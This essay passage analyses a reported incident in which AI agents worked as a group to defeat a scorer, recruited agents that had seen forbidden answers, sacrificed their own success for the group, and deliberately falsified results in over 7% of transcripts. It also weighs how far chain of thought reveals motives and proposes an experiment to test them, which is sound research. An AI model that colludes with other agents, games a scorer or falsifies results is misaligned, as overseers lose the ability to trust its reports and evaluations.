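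Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain if each wanted only a high score for itself. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents risked their own chances of success to help the group. The group recruited agents that had already seen forbidden answers or were near the end of their runs. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that expects to fail loses little by sacrificing itself, but if it wanted only its own success, it would have no reason to help the others either. It may also have valued the group's success, or other agents may have persuaded it. The group as a whole had a clearer aim, which was to defeat the scorer.

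A chain of thought is also model output, so the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified applies to it too. To infer a motive from it, an investigator has to assume that the written reasoning reflects what led to the action. That is plausible here, because Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. But more than 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases the investigators saw were all obvious tests. The investigators also relied on AI to analyse the transcripts because there was so much material.

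OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discusses the agents' persistence as well as reward hacking, or getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a desire for a high score belongs in the reward function and persistence belongs in the planner. An agent with an ordinary wish to pass a test might go to extreme lengths because training had taught it never to give up. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them.

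An experiment like those in *Discovering Agents* could test the motive more directly. Researchers could convince new copies of the agents that the scorer ignores how they obtain the codes. If the agents had joined the attack to get past the scorer, the copies should lose interest in it, but if the copies carried on, the agents probably wanted something else. The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
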